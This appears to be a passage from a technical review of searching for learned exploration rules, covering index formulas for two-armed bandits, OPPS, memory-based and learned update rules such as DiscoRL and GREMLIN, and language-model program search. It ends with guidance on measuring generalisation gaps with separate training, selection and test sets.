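Many of the formulas describe the same rule. An index rule uses only the order of the scores, so a, 2 × a, a × a and √a all lead to playing the machine with the better average. Algebra could identify some of these duplicates, but a program that caught them all would be very hard to write, so Maes and colleagues use a numerical test. They draw 1,024 random settings of the four variables and sort them by each formula's value. If two formulas put all the settings in the same order, the program treats them as one rule and keeps the shorter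 formula.

Three settings show how the test works. Let a = 0.6 and n = 4 in setting A, a = 0.5 and n = 1 in setting B, and a = 0.3 and n = 2 in setting C. The formulas a and √a both give the order A, B, C. The formula a + 1/n has the values 0.85, 1.5 and 0.8 and gives the order B, A, C, so it must be a different rule.

About 9.5 million formulas failed because they divided by zero or took the logarithm of a negative number. The other 24 million produced 99,020 distinct orderings. The test is approximate. It might merge formulas that differ only in unusual circumstances, because they agree on all 1,024 settings. It also keeps some formulas separate that always lead to the same choices. For example, a + t always picks the same machine as a, since t is the same for both machines at any moment, but t varies across the random settings, so the two formulas order them differently. These duplicates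 only add computing time.

### A bandit whose machines are formulas

Scoring all 99,020 rules with 10,000 games each would take about a billion games. Most of those games would be wasted, because most of the formulas are bad and a few games are enough to show it. It is hard to focus a limited number of games on the promising formulas without giving up too early on one that had an unlucky start. Maes and colleagues treat this as another case of the gambler's dilemma.

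The search treats each formula as a machine in a second, much larger bandit. To play a formula, the computer runs one complete game with it on one training problem, and the reward is the negative of that game's regret. A formula's successive plays go through the 100 training problems in order. UCB1-Tuned, a hand-designed bandit rule, decides which formula to play next. After ten million steps, the search returns the formula with the highest average reward.

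Ten million steps give an average of about 100 games per formula, enough for roughly one pass through the training problems, but the formulas scoring best so far get far more. Only the quality of the final choice counts, so regret during the search doesn't matter. Researchers call this kind of problem *pure exploration*, and rules based on upper confidence bounds also work well for it. Maes and colleagues estimate that the method is 100 to 1,000 times faster than scoring every formula in full.

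The search took 22 minutes on a single core for games of 100 plays, and just under three hours for games of 1,000. For games of 100 plays, the 16-weight search used about 27 times as much processor time, partly because it ran for a generous number of rounds. The bandit approach would be harder to extend to weights, because weights vary continuously and so there is no finite list of machines to play. In 2012 nobody knew how to make bandit methods for continuous values work with hundreds or thousands of parameters.

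### Regret at the horizon used in training

The table gives the average regret, in coins, on the 10,000 fresh problems. Every tuned or learned rule plays games of the length it was trained for.

| Rule | 10 plays | 100 plays | 1,000 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1, default C = 2 | 1.07 | 5.57 | 20.1 |
| UCB1-Tuned | 0.75 | 2.28 | 5.43 |
| KL-UCB, constant tuned on the prior | 0.73 | 2.10 | 5.12 |
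| UCB1, constant tuned on the prior | 0.74 | 2.05 | 4.91 |
| Best formula | 0.72 | 1.85 | 4.16 |
| 16 weights | 0.72 | 1.84 | 4.04 |
| 81 weights | 0.72 | 1.82 | 3.95 |

(KL-UCB resembles UCB1 but computes its confidence intervals in a way that is more exact for win-or-lose pay-outs.)

The 81-weight rule loses 11% less than tuned UCB1 in games of 100 plays and 20% less in games of 1,000. In games of 10 plays, the differences are too small to matter in practice. For comparison, the best of the fifty "try each machine m times, then commit" rules loses 4.1 coins in a game of 100 plays under the same prior.

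Tuning the older rules makes this comparison fair. UCB1 with its default constant uses no knowledge of the prior, whereas the learned rules were trained on 100 problems drawn from it. If the learned rules beat only the default version, the cause could be either the richer candidate set or the training. Maes and colleagues therefore tuned the constants of the older rules in the same way as the weights of the learned rules, with the same cross-entropy search, number of rounds and prior. For UCB1, this means searching a candidate set with one parameter.

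Most of the benefit over the textbook formula comes from using the prior at all, and the larger candidate sets add a smaller improvement. At 100 plays, the 81-weight rule has 3.75 coins less regret than default UCB1, and tuning UCB1's single constant accounts for 3.52 of those coins, or 94%. The share is also 94% at 1,000 plays. Tuning makes less difference when the baseline is UCB1-Tuned, which was already a good choice for win-or-lose machines. Two of the older rules, UCB2 and ε-greedy, never caught up with UCB1-Tuned even after tuning. UCB2 is a variant of UCB1 that plays the chosen machine several times in a row, and ε-greedy usually plays the machine with the better average but sometimes picks one at random.

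The search also pushed some of the rules' constants outside the range their theory allows. The constant in KL-UCB should be zero or more, but the tuned values lie between −1.2 and −1.8. One of the constants in ε-greedy should be below 1, but at the two shorter horizons it came out at about 1.5 and 1.3. Maes and colleagues write that the search stayed within such limits without being constrained to, but their own figures contradict this. If anything, the out-of-range values make the baselines stronger in simulation, but the original rules' guarantees no longer apply.

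The order among the learned rules is less certain. Using 81 weights instead of 16 saves 0.02 coins at 100 plays, and a different draw of 100 training problems could easily reverse that. Maes and colleagues don't report repeated searches on new training samples, which would show how much the results vary. But all the learned rules, including the second-best formulas at 1.92 and 4.29, beat all the older ones at 100 and 1,000 plays, so the overall advantage is unlikely to be due to chance in one search.

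A rule can also have a lower average regret than another by doing much better on a few problems and slightly worse on most. Maes and colleagues therefore counted on how many of the 10,000 fresh problems each rule had lower expected regret than UCB1-Tuned. The 81-weight rule did so on 84.6% of them at 100 plays, and the 16-weight rule on 91.3% at 1,000 plays. For tuned UCB1, the figures were 78.1% and 83.1%. At 100 plays, tuned UCB1 beat UCB1-Tuned slightly more often than the best formula did (76.8%), even though the formula had the lower average regret. A designer who cares about the number of wins can make that the score the search optimises.

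### What the winning formulas do

For each horizon, the search returned a formula short enough to examine:

- 10 plays: √n · (a − ½)
- 100 plays: a + 1/(n + ½)
- 1,000 plays: a + 3/(n + 2)

Like UCB1, the formulas for the two longer games add a bonus to each machine's average, and the bonus shrinks as the gambler plays that machine more. But it shrinks faster than in UCB1, roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n. After one play of each machine, the 100-play formula gives a bonus of 0.67, about twice that of tuned UCB1. After ten plays of each, its bonus is 0.10, compared with 0.23 for tuned UCB1. The learned rule therefore does most of its exploring at the start, when there is still plenty of time to use what the gambler learns. The formula for 1,000 plays has a larger bonus, which fits the principle that longer games justify more exploration.

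Neither bonus depends on t, so a machine's score stays the same while the gambler plays the other one. In UCB1 the logarithm keeps growing, so a neglected machine's score slowly rises until the gambler tries it again. Under the 100-play formula, a machine that loses its first two plays has a score of 0.4, and the gambler returns to it only if the other machine's score drops to that level. The rule will therefore sometimes abandon the better machine for good. In an endless game this would be a serious flaw, because the loss would continue with every play, but in a game of 100 plays the rule loses less through such mistakes than it gains by exploring less.

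Other high-scoring formulas have the same shape. The second-best formula for 100 plays is a + min(1/n, ln 2), and the second-best for 1,000 plays is equivalent to 1/n + 1/(2 − a), which also rises with the average and falls with n. About 50 of the 99,020 rules beat every older rule at 100 plays, and about 80 did at 1,000. In *Automatic discovery of ranking formulas for playing with multi-armed bandits*, Maes, Wehenkel and Ernst had earlier searched for formulas on twelve fixed problems instead of a sample from a prior, and found a + C/n. With C = 3.5, it beat an optimised UCB1 on all twelve.

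Under the formula for ten plays, by contrast, a machine whose average is above one half has a positive score, which increases as the gambler keeps playing it. A machine whose average is below one half has a negative score, and the rule drops it if the other machine's average is above one half. If both averages are equal and below one half, the rule picks the machine with fewer plays. Twice the score is the usual statistic for testing whether a rate differs from one half, so the rule plays the machine with the strongest evidence of being better than an average machine from this prior.

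A short horizon favours such a rule because few plays remain in which to use what exploration reveals. Suppose the player has used five of the ten coins, the left machine has paid on three of its four plays, and the right machine has failed on its only one. UCB1 with C = 2 gives them scores of 1.65 and 1.79 and plays the right machine. The learned formula gives 0.5 and −0.5 and plays the left. Under the uniform prior, the left machine's expected rate is 2/3 and the right machine's is 1/3, so playing the right machine once lowers the expected winnings from that play by a third of a coin. The right machine would have to pay four times in a row before its expected rate exceeded 2/3, and by then only one coin would be left.

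The threshold of one half comes from the prior. In the work on twelve fixed problems, a similar formula, n·(a − C), performed best, provided that C lay between the rates of the two best machines. The better machine's score then tends to rise each time the gambler plays it, and the worse machine's score tends to fall. The formula's performance fell quickly as C moved away from its best value. When the rates vary from game to game, no constant can lie between them every time. If the two rates are uniform, C lies between them with probability 2C(1 − C), which is greatest at C = ½, where it equals one half.

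In the other half of the games, the two rates are on the same side of the threshold. If both are above it, the rule can settle on the worse machine, since that machine's score also grows with use. If both are below it, each play tends to lower a machine's score, so the rule keeps switching between them. With rates of 0.4 and 0.3, for instance, it eventually gives the worse machine one play in five for the rest of the game. These faults reduce the total reward only slightly in ten plays, but much more in a long game.

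Maes and colleagues take this formula as a sign that optimism, the principle behind UCB1 and its relatives, may be the wrong approach for short games. The evidence is weak, because the ten-play formula loses 0.72 coins and the tuned optimistic rules lose 0.73 and 0.74. The search did show that a rule based on a different principle can do just as well, and someone starting from confidence intervals would probably not have thought of this one.

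### From slot machines to states and actions

Playing a slot machine does not change it, but in many other problems an action changes the situation. A *Markov decision process* describes such a problem by its states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards for these moves. A bandit is the special case with a single state. Castronovo, Maes, Fonteneau and Ernst extended the formula search to these processes in the proceedings of the *10th European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning* (2012), edited by Deisenroth, Szepesvári and Peters. The method later became known as OPPS, for offline, prior-based policy search.

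Every problem in the prior has 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state leads to one of two randomly chosen states, with random probabilities, and about one in ten of these possible moves carries a reward. Each step of delay reduces a reward's value by half a percent. The decision-maker gets one uninterrupted run in an unknown process and has to learn while collecting rewards.

The history of such a run is too long and irregular to put into a short formula, so OPPS first condenses it. At each step, the rule:

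1. estimates the process from the history, using the observed frequencies of the moves and the average rewards;
2. solves the estimated process by *value iteration*, a standard procedure that repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it;
3. puts the results into the formula to obtain a score for each available action;
4. takes the action with the highest score.

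The second step produces two kinds of value. V is the total reward expected from the current state if the estimates are right and all later choices are optimal. Q is the same total if the decision-maker first takes a particular action. The formulas can combine Q and V with the action's estimated immediate reward, the number N of times the decision-maker has taken it in this state, the time, and the current discount on rewards.

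The search worked as before. A limit of five symbols and a ranking test with 1,000 random settings left 3,834 distinct formulas, and a bandit algorithm chose among them for a million steps. This time each step drew a new process from the prior, instead of taking the next one from a fixed list of 100, and ran the chosen formula on it for about 2,400 actions. The number of training problems therefore grew with the computing budget.

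The winning formula was N × Q − N, or N·(Q − 1), and on fresh processes from the same prior it beat R-max, a well-known optimistic method. An action never taken in the current state has N = 0, so its score is 0. Once some action has an estimated value above 1, its score is positive and the rule stops trying new actions in that state. If every action tried so far has a value below 1, their scores are negative and the rule tries another. The researchers left explaining the formula's success to future work, but they noticed that it closely resembles n·(a − C), which was also found by search and also sticks with whatever is good enough.

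*Bayes Adaptive Reinforcement Learning versus Off-line Prior-based Policy Search* (Castronovo, Ernst and Fonteneau, 2014) builds its formulas from different variables. They combine three versions of Q, each computed from a different estimate of the process. One estimate adds the observed moves to the prior's expectations. Another starts as if each action had already led once to every state, and the last as if each action had once left the state unchanged. The three versions of Q grow closer as real observations accumulate, so the differences between them indicate how much is still unknown about an action. A formula can use these differences to guide exploration without containing N.

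This version of OPPS needed five to eight hours of search before the first decision, and then about 40 to 50 milliseconds per decision. BAMCP, the Bayesian planning method that the researchers compared it with, needs almost no preparation but builds a new tree of possible futures before every action, which took up to three seconds in their tests. OPPS therefore suits problems where there is plenty of computing time beforehand but little during use. Maes, Fonteneau and colleagues also applied the same bandit search over formulas to standard reinforcement-learning benchmarks, to find policies that people can read.

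The number of formulas grows quickly with their length. *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues, 2015) lists 12 distinct formulas with at most two symbols, 226 with at most four and 7,407 with at most six. It also notes that, with enough steps, the bandit algorithm will very probably identify the best formula in the set, but the set may not contain a good one.

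## Searching larger sets: networks with memory, learned algorithms and programs

Index rules and short formulas use only a few numbers that a designer picked in advance, such as a machine's average pay-out. Researchers have since searched much larger sets of neural networks with memory, networks that replace part of a learning algorithm, or whole computer programs. Nobody can score more than a tiny fraction of these candidates, so the result depends heavily on how the search moves from one candidate to the next.

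### Networks that learn in their memory

RL², a recurrent network by Duan and colleagues, stores what it learns about each new problem only in its memory. It receives the current observation, its last action, the reward for that action and a signal when an attempt ends, and it returns a probability for each possible action. If a problem allows several attempts, such as repeated runs through the same maze, the memory carries over between attempts and resets only when a new problem starts. The score is the sum of the rewards from all the attempts, so the search favours networks that explore the maze first and head straight for the goal later.

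The probabilities also make the search easier. Unlike the choices of an index rule, they shift slightly with every change in the weights, so the average score has a slope to follow. A *policy gradient* estimates that slope from simulated games:

slope of expected reward = E[ Σ Gₜ · ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the network gave to its action aₜ after the history hₜ, Gₜ is the reward collected from then on, and ∇ is the slope with respect to the weights.

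A rule with one weight w chooses between two machines with rates 0.6 and 0.4 for a single play. It plays the better machine with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The expected reward is 0.4 + 0.2p, which rises by 0.05 per unit of w at w = 0. One simulated game gives an estimate of this slope: +½ if the better machine is played and pays, −½ if the worse machine is played and pays, and 0 otherwise. These outcomes have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so the estimates average 0.05, matching the slope. A single estimate has a standard deviation of 0.35, seven times the slope, so it takes about 200 games for the slope to be twice the standard error of the average estimate. Subtracting ½ from every reward leaves the expected estimate unchanged and roughly halves the number of games needed.

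This method needs only the rewards and the probabilities of the actions taken, so the simulator can be a black box. The slope estimate is right on average, but its noise grows with the horizon because each action gets credit for all the reward that follows it. Many systems reduce the noise by training a second network to predict future reward, but errors in those predictions bias the estimate. Even an exact slope only points towards nearby improvements, which is why plain networks never learned to read the coded machine in the oracle bandit.

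On small bandits, trained networks of this kind come close to the Bayes-optimal rule. On larger problems, memory becomes a constraint. A recurrent network must compress a long history into a memory of fixed size. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, keeps a window of past steps and can refer back to any of them, but it needs more computation as the window grows. Hoppmann and Scholz trace memory-based learners from RL² to the Adaptive Agent, a large DeepMind system with a transformer as its memory. They list several techniques behind its abilities, including distillation, in which a new network learns by imitating a trained one, and an automated curriculum, which chooses the training problems as the agent improves.

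### Replacing part of a learning algorithm

In an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, a network called the agent starts with random weights and learns to act in one environment, such as a video game. A *loss function* scores its recent behaviour, and an *optimiser* uses the slope of the loss to change the agent's weights. In DQN (deep Q-network), the loss trains the agent to predict how much reward each action will bring. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes actions that did better than expected more likely, but limits how much one update can change the agent's behaviour.

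A second network with weights η can replace the hand-designed loss or optimiser in those algorithms. Each problem is then a whole environment, and its horizon is the agent's entire training run, often millions of steps. When the learned algorithm is used, the agent stores what it learns about the environment in its own weights, while η stays fixed.

One way to search for η is to differentiate through the agent's updates. The score after K updates depends on the agent's final weights, which depend on the weights one update earlier, and so on, with each update using η. Applying the chain rule backwards through all K updates gives the slope of the score with respect to η, called the *meta-gradient*. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning applies the same idea to the agent's starting weights, searching for weights that need only a few ordinary updates. Hoppmann and Scholz count it as the first landmark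 among gradient-based meta-learners.

Meta-gradients require differentiable updates, and computing them means storing or recomputing every intermediate agent. The gradient also contains a product with one factor per update, which tends to explode or vanish over a long run. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that researchers usually cut the calculation short for this reason, which biases the search.

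The bias can be large. Suppose a learner estimates an unknown number from noisy readings, and each update moves the estimate a fraction η of the way towards the latest reading. If the readings have a variance of 1, an update changes the expected squared error from v to (1 − η)²·v + η². Starting from an error of 9, the best fraction for a single update is η = 0.9, which leaves an error of 0.9, while η = 0.1 leaves 7.3. After fifty updates, η = 0.9 gives 0.82 and η = 0.1 gives 0.05. A search that compares rules after one update would therefore choose η = 0.9 over η = 0.1, although its error after fifty updates is about fifteen times as large.

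*Evolution strategies* avoid differentiating through the updates. The computer makes many copies of η, adds different random noise to each, trains complete agents with every altered rule and records their final scores. The slope is then approximately

(1/σ) · E[ ε · F(η + σε) ],

where ε is a list of standard bell-curve noise values, σ sets the size of the noise, and F is the final score. The weights move towards the alterations that scored well. Nothing has to be smooth, and the search can score a training run from start to finish. In return, each score costs at least one complete training run, and the estimate gets noisier as the number of weights grows. It is also biased, since the formula gives the slope of the average score over a cloud of nearby rules, so the search may pass over a narrow peak in favour of a broad region of good rules. Goldie and colleagues used 64 altered copies at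 a time. They cite earlier work in which evolution often found better algorithms than meta-gradients did.

### Programs proposed by a language model

Unlike a learned network, which is hard to read, a program can be as readable as a formula. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, from 2021, represented loss functions as graphs of mathematical operations, changed the graphs at random and kept the best. Losses trained in simple environments also worked on Atari games. But random changes waste many trials. As Goldie and colleagues point out, the search that found the optimiser Lion scored 30,000 programs in a single run, although it began from hand-designed optimisers. In reinforcement learning, each of those trials would be a full training run.

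A language model can make more promising changes, so a search may need only tens of candidates. The search program gives the model the code of a good candidate, perhaps with its score, and prompts it for an improved version. The search program then runs the new version on the training problems and adds it to the pool if the new version works. High-scoring programs are more likely to be the next starting point. The method doesn't need slopes, but it does need an automatic score and usually a working program to start from. The model's proposals tend to resemble algorithms that were common in its training text.

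### The same components, found in different ways

These methods are hard to compare across papers because each paper searches for something different. Goldie and colleagues therefore applied several methods to the same learned components. For each component, they first trained a network, using evolution strategies in most cases and meta-gradients in one. They then distilled this network into another network of the same size, a network with layers half as wide and, where practical, a formula. Where a suitable starting program existed, they also used OpenAI's language model o3-mini to propose programs.

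Training used either a simulated four-legged robot or four simplified Atari games. Testing used all of these plus three other simulated robots, a pole-balancing task and a survival game. One component, a complete update rule called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), was trained on small grid worlds and tested on the simplified Atari games.

| Learned component | In the training environments | In other environments |
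|---|---|---|
| PPO's penalty on large changes, 7 inputs | Networks lead, language model clearly worse | Language model best |
| Simple optimiser, 8 inputs | Language model best | Language model best |
| OPEN, an optimiser with about 20 inputs | Networks lead, language model and formulas fail | Networks lead, language model and formulas fail |
| OPEN with memory | Original network strong, distilled copies poor | Language model ahead of the original network |
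| LPG, with memory | Not reported | Distilled copies ahead of the original network on average |

The language model's programs did well elsewhere largely because they stayed close to the algorithms they started from. Its version of the penalty resembles PPO's, and its replacement for OPEN with memory is nearly the standard optimiser Adam. People had already refined PPO and Adam on a wide range of problems. The optimiser programs also benefited from a learning rate that the researchers tuned separately in every test environment, which amounts to some training on the test problems.

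Distilling a network into another of the same size often slightly improved performance outside the training environments, probably because imitation reduces some of the original's overfitting. It needs no extra simulation, since the copy learns from artificial inputs labelled with the original's outputs. Halving the layers sometimes made performance worse. Distillation also failed for OPEN with memory, where the copy was trained on sequences of at most 100 steps but had to run for up to tens of thousands. The formulas generalised no better than the networks, and some produced invalid numbers in new environments.

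Goldie and colleagues recommend using a language model when the component has few, easily explained inputs, a good hand-designed version exists, and tuning in the new environment is possible. For components with many inputs, they recommend training a network and then trying a copy of the same size. They ran each search only once, so the smaller differences could be luck. The failure on OPEN's 20 inputs also depends on the language model used, o3-mini, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

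### A rule learned from 103 games

DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) is the largest search for a learned update rule described here. The rule is a network that takes the agent's actions, rewards and outputs and returns targets, which are the action probabilities and predictions the agent should have produced. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets. In most algorithms a person decides what the agent should predict, usually future reward. DiscoRL agents also output extra numbers with no preset meaning, and meta-training determines what they represent. After training, some of these numbers predicted large rewards or how random the agent's later choices would be.

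The rule doesn't take in the game's images, so agents with different inputs, numbers of actions and network designs can all use it. Mêlée's exploration rule could similarly transfer from rectangles to medical records.

Oh and colleagues trained many agents in parallel, each in its own game and all with the same update rule. They measured how well the agents were doing and adjusted the rule by differentiating through the agents' updates. The first version, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games. The second, Disco103, also used ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of first-person tasks in three dimensions. Gaspard (2026), who tested the same method on a much smaller scale in *GREMLIN*, reports that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips and that Disco57 took about 34 billion game steps to reach its best rule.

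The researchers then froze each rule and used it to train new agents from scratch on games not used in the search. They tested Disco57 on games including ProcGen and DMLab-30, and both versions on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing algorithms on several challenging benchmarks. It also worked for agents with more weights and more data than those in the search.

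Performance improved with more games and more experience. This is good evidence that a larger training set helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of the number of games from the effect of their variety, because the 46 games added for Disco103 were also more complex and of a different kind.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) audits Disco103 on small tasks and finds more mixed results. In Catch, where a paddle has to meet a falling ball, agents did well when Luo multiplied all rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. The rule carries a memory from one update to the next, and when Luo reset it after every update, agents failed with rewards smaller than normal. On two tasks without episodes, Disco103 beat DQN on one (0.94 against 0.77, where 1 is the best possible) and lost on the other (0.73 against 0.96). After Luo reversed the controls in Catch, Disco103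 seemed to recover faster than DQN, but the advantage disappeared once both stored the same amount of past experience.

### Sixteen games made at random

DiscoRL relied on human-designed games, which are in limited supply. In November 2026, Gaspard, an independent researcher, tested whether random neural networks could provide the games instead.

Each game has a state of 32 numbers, four actions and 128 steps. One fixed random network computes the next state from the current state and the action, with added noise in some games. A second sets a preferred action for every state, and any other action loses half a point. A third gives the next state a score between −½ and ½. Many such games would be useless for training, so Gaspard kept only those on which a variant of DQN reliably beat simple strategies, such as repeating one action. The training set is sixteen of the first 48 games to pass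 this test.

Meta-training took 225 million steps, less than a hundredth of Disco57's total, and about 616 hours of GPU time. New agents trained with the frozen rule then scored higher than agents trained with the same rule before meta-training on all 26 test games: the sixteen training games, four others from the same generator and six designed by people. On the four new generated games, the rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, about as much as on the training games. It did much less well on the human-designed ones:

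| Game | Rule before training | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

(Average scores of five agents after four million steps. Higher is better.)

GREMLIN's average score stays below DQN's on all six. Scores also vary widely between agents. In Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, close to DQN's average, but the other two scored 19 and 34, far below the untrained rule.

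The results show that training an update rule on artificial games can help it on real ones. They come from a single discovery run, so nobody knows how often such a run would succeed. It is also unclear whether the shortfall comes from too little training or from generated games that are too alike. In Acrobot, for instance, an agent has to build up momentum long before it reaches the goal, while the generated games give a reward at every step.

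Disco103's results in the table understate what it can do, because Gaspard used small agents that read the Atari console's memory and trained them for four million steps instead of the 200 million in the original evaluation. Disco103 still lost to DQN on two of the four Atari games, although all four were in its training set. A learned rule's performance can evidently depend on the kind of agent and the length of training used in the search.

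### Programs tested on new problems

A language-model search can score well on its own training problem without finding anything more general. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) searched for improved versions of three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and SAC. The language model rewrote up to five parts of the code, at first one at a time, and a UCB1-style rule chose which part to work on next. Short training runs eliminated most candidates, which reduced the computation for one search from an estimated 1,330 GPU-hours to 87. The final program beat its starting point in all 26 combinations of algorithm and task, with median gains of 32% to 84%.

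Each of those searches used a single task, however, and the gains were measured on that same task. The researchers ran five finalists with the same three random seeds and reported the best, so the winning score is partly due to luck. On one robot task the average return rose 141-fold, but the three runs behind that average scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9. When the search began from stronger public code, the median gain on nine tasks fell to 2.6%. Li, Ge and colleagues also report that some of the programs transferred to new tasks. Ke, Li and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* that scoring programs on a fixed set of problems can lead to overfitting, so they generate new problems during the search.

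The clearest test on larger problems comes from Google DeepMind. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tried to improve counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a method for computing strategies in games with hidden information, such as poker. CFR plays against itself many times. At every decision point, it keeps a running total for each action of how much more that action would have earned than the current strategy. It then plays the actions with positive totals, in proportion to their size, and its final answer is the average of all the strategies it used. The measure of quality is *exploitability*, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best reply while the others keep to their strategies.

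The search used AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's system for evolving code with a language model. It could rewrite how CFR adds up the totals, turns them into a strategy and averages the strategies. Candidates ran for 1,000 iterations on four small games: three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, Goofspiel with four cards and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. The tests used fourteen other games, including versions of these four with an extra player, card or die side, and games of two new types, Blotto and Battleship. The computer calculated exploitability exactly, so luck in the deals did not affect the results.

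The winning program, VAD-CFR, had lower exploitability than all seven existing methods on 15 of the 18 games and was among the top three on the rest. Four of the 18 were training games, so it came first on at least 11 of the 14 new ones. In three-player Leduc poker, its exploitability fell below 0.001, while most of the older methods levelled off above that. With six-sided dice, it only matched them.

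Li, Schultz and colleagues then removed parts of the program one at a time. Without a component that tracks how much the totals fluctuate, exploitability was typically seven times higher on the training games but only 7% higher on the new ones, so that component mainly fitted the program to the four training games. Three other parts mattered on both sets of games. One shrinks negative totals quickly. At iteration 100 it multiplies them by 0.39, so less than 1% of an old total is left five iterations later. Another adjusts the strategy for a predicted next change in the totals.

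The program's most important part excludes the first 500 iterations from the final average. Without it, exploitability on the new games was typically 100 times higher. Like the gambler's formulas, the program suits the horizon it was trained for. The search and the tests both used 1,000 iterations, and a run stopped after 400 would have no average to return.

A simplified version with only these three parts was about six times worse on the training games but typically had 24% lower exploitability on the new ones. That improvement is less certain than VAD-CFR's results, because the researchers had seen scores on the new games when they decided what to keep. The study is also based on only one AlphaEvolve run. A parallel search over a different family of game-solving methods gave a similar result, finding a method with the lowest exploitability on 12 of 18 games.

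Larger programs can transfer as well. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) used language-model agents to revise solvers for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true or proving that none exist. The agents started from the code of five solvers from the field's 2024 competition and revised it over 70 rounds. In each round, 800 computers ran the new version on the competition's 400 problems, and a checker verified its answers.

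On the 2025 competition's problems, which were not used in the search, the three best evolved solvers solved 347, 345 and 344. The gold and silver medallists solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. Yu and colleagues withheld the competition's official score from the agents for the first 33 rounds, to discourage changes that would raise the score without improving the solver. If they picked the top three by their 2025 results, the best solver's lead of 13 problems somewhat overstates its advantage, but the third-best still beat the gold medallist by ten.

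## Measuring the loss that comes from a finite sample

A learned rule can perform worse than the best possible rule because its training problems were unrepresentative, the search missed a better candidate, or the candidate set didn't contain one. Drawing more training problems reduces only the first of these losses, so it helps to measure them separately.

### Splitting the shortfall

As before, J(x) is the expected regret of rule x over the whole prior, and Ĵ(x) is its average regret on the N training problems. Let b be the Bayes-optimal rule, c the candidate with the lowest J, and r the rule that the search returns. Then

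J(r) − J(b) = [J(r) − Ĵ(r)] + [Ĵ(r) − Ĵ(c)] + [Ĵ(c) − J(c)] + [J(c) − J(b)].

The intermediate terms in this telescoping sum cancel in pairs, so the equation always holds. For example, the search over the "play each machine m times, then commit" rules tried all fifty on five training problems, in which one machine paid 95% of the time and the other 5%. It returned m = 2, although m = 6 is the best candidate under the uniform prior.

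| Part | Meaning | Coins in the example |
|---|---|---|
| J(r) − Ĵ(r) | Generalisation gap | 6.0 − 2.4 = 3.6 |
| Ĵ(r) − Ĵ(c) | Returned rule against best candidate, on the training problems | 2.4 − 5.4 = −3.0 |
| Ĵ(c) − J(c) | How unusually hard the training problems were for the best candidate | 5.4 − 4.1 = 1.3 |
| J(c) − J(b) | Limits of the candidate set | 4.1 − 1.8 = 2.3 |

(The 1.8 coins for the Bayes-optimal rule are an upper limit, since the 81-weight rule already does that well. The candidate set may therefore cost slightly more than 2.3 coins.)

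Choosing the rule on this sample lost 1.9 coins, the difference between 6.0 and 4.1. The generalisation gap is almost twice as large because it measures how far the training score was from the rule's true score, rather than the loss from the choice. Even with unlimited training problems, the designer would still have lost 2.3 coins because of the candidate set.

Each part needs a different test. Scoring the returned rule on fresh problems estimates J(r), and subtracting its training score gives the gap. If running the search for longer, or from other random starting points, on the same training problems lowers the training regret, the original search missed a better-scoring rule. For the 16-weight rule, a tenth of the search time gave nearly the same result, so searching for longer would have gained little.

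Comparing the chosen rule with the exact Bayes-optimal rule, which a computer can find for two machines and 100 coins, shows the limits of the candidate set. For larger problems, the designer can enlarge the set and see how much the score on fresh problems improves. With 100 coins, going from 16 to 81 weights saved only 0.02 coins. Repeating the whole search on new training samples shows how much the result depends on the sample drawn.

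### The test procedure

A sound test uses three separate sets of problems from the same prior:

1. Run the search on the training problems.
2. Use a second set, the selection problems, for every choice that remains, such as which of several runs to keep, when to stop the search and how large to make the candidate set.
3. Freeze one rule and score it once on the final problems.
4. Tune the baselines in the same way, with the same prior and computing budget, and score them on the same final problems.
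5. Report the average difference with its standard error, together with the results on individual problems.

The selection problems are necessary because any problem that influences a choice becomes part of the training. A designer who tries ten candidate sets and reports the best score on the final problems has trained on those problems by using them to choose among the ten. When the problems come from a simulator, extra sets of problems are easy to generate, so there is rarely a good reason to reuse one.

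Training scores can't replace the final test. *Tradeoffs in the Empirical Evaluation of Competing Algorithm Designs*, by Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, points out that the chosen design's training score is a biased estimate of its later performance, and that the bias grows as the training set shrinks. The paper studies algorithm configuration, the search for good settings of a problem-solving program. This is the same statistical problem, with solvers in place of bandit rules.

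*Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) describes a benchmark whose creators put the easier problems in the training set and the ones that reference solvers couldn't finish in the test set. A random split would have avoided this. The paper also reports a case in which training and test scores had a correlation of only 0.42 among the best fifth of randomly sampled settings. The search has to choose among these top settings, so a high correlation across all settings would be weak evidence that training scores can guide the choice.

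The standard error from the final problems covers only the noise in testing one rule, and another training sample might have produced a different rule. Li and Yang state that the standard errors in their own experiments are calculated for a fixed trained network. The final problems also come from the assumed prior, so testing on them can't show that the prior is wrong.

Results on individual problems matter because an average can hide large losses on a few of them. They also make comparisons more precise when two rules are tested on the same problems, since a hard problem raises both regrets and its effect largely cancels in the difference between them.

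### Training and fresh-problem curves from 2012

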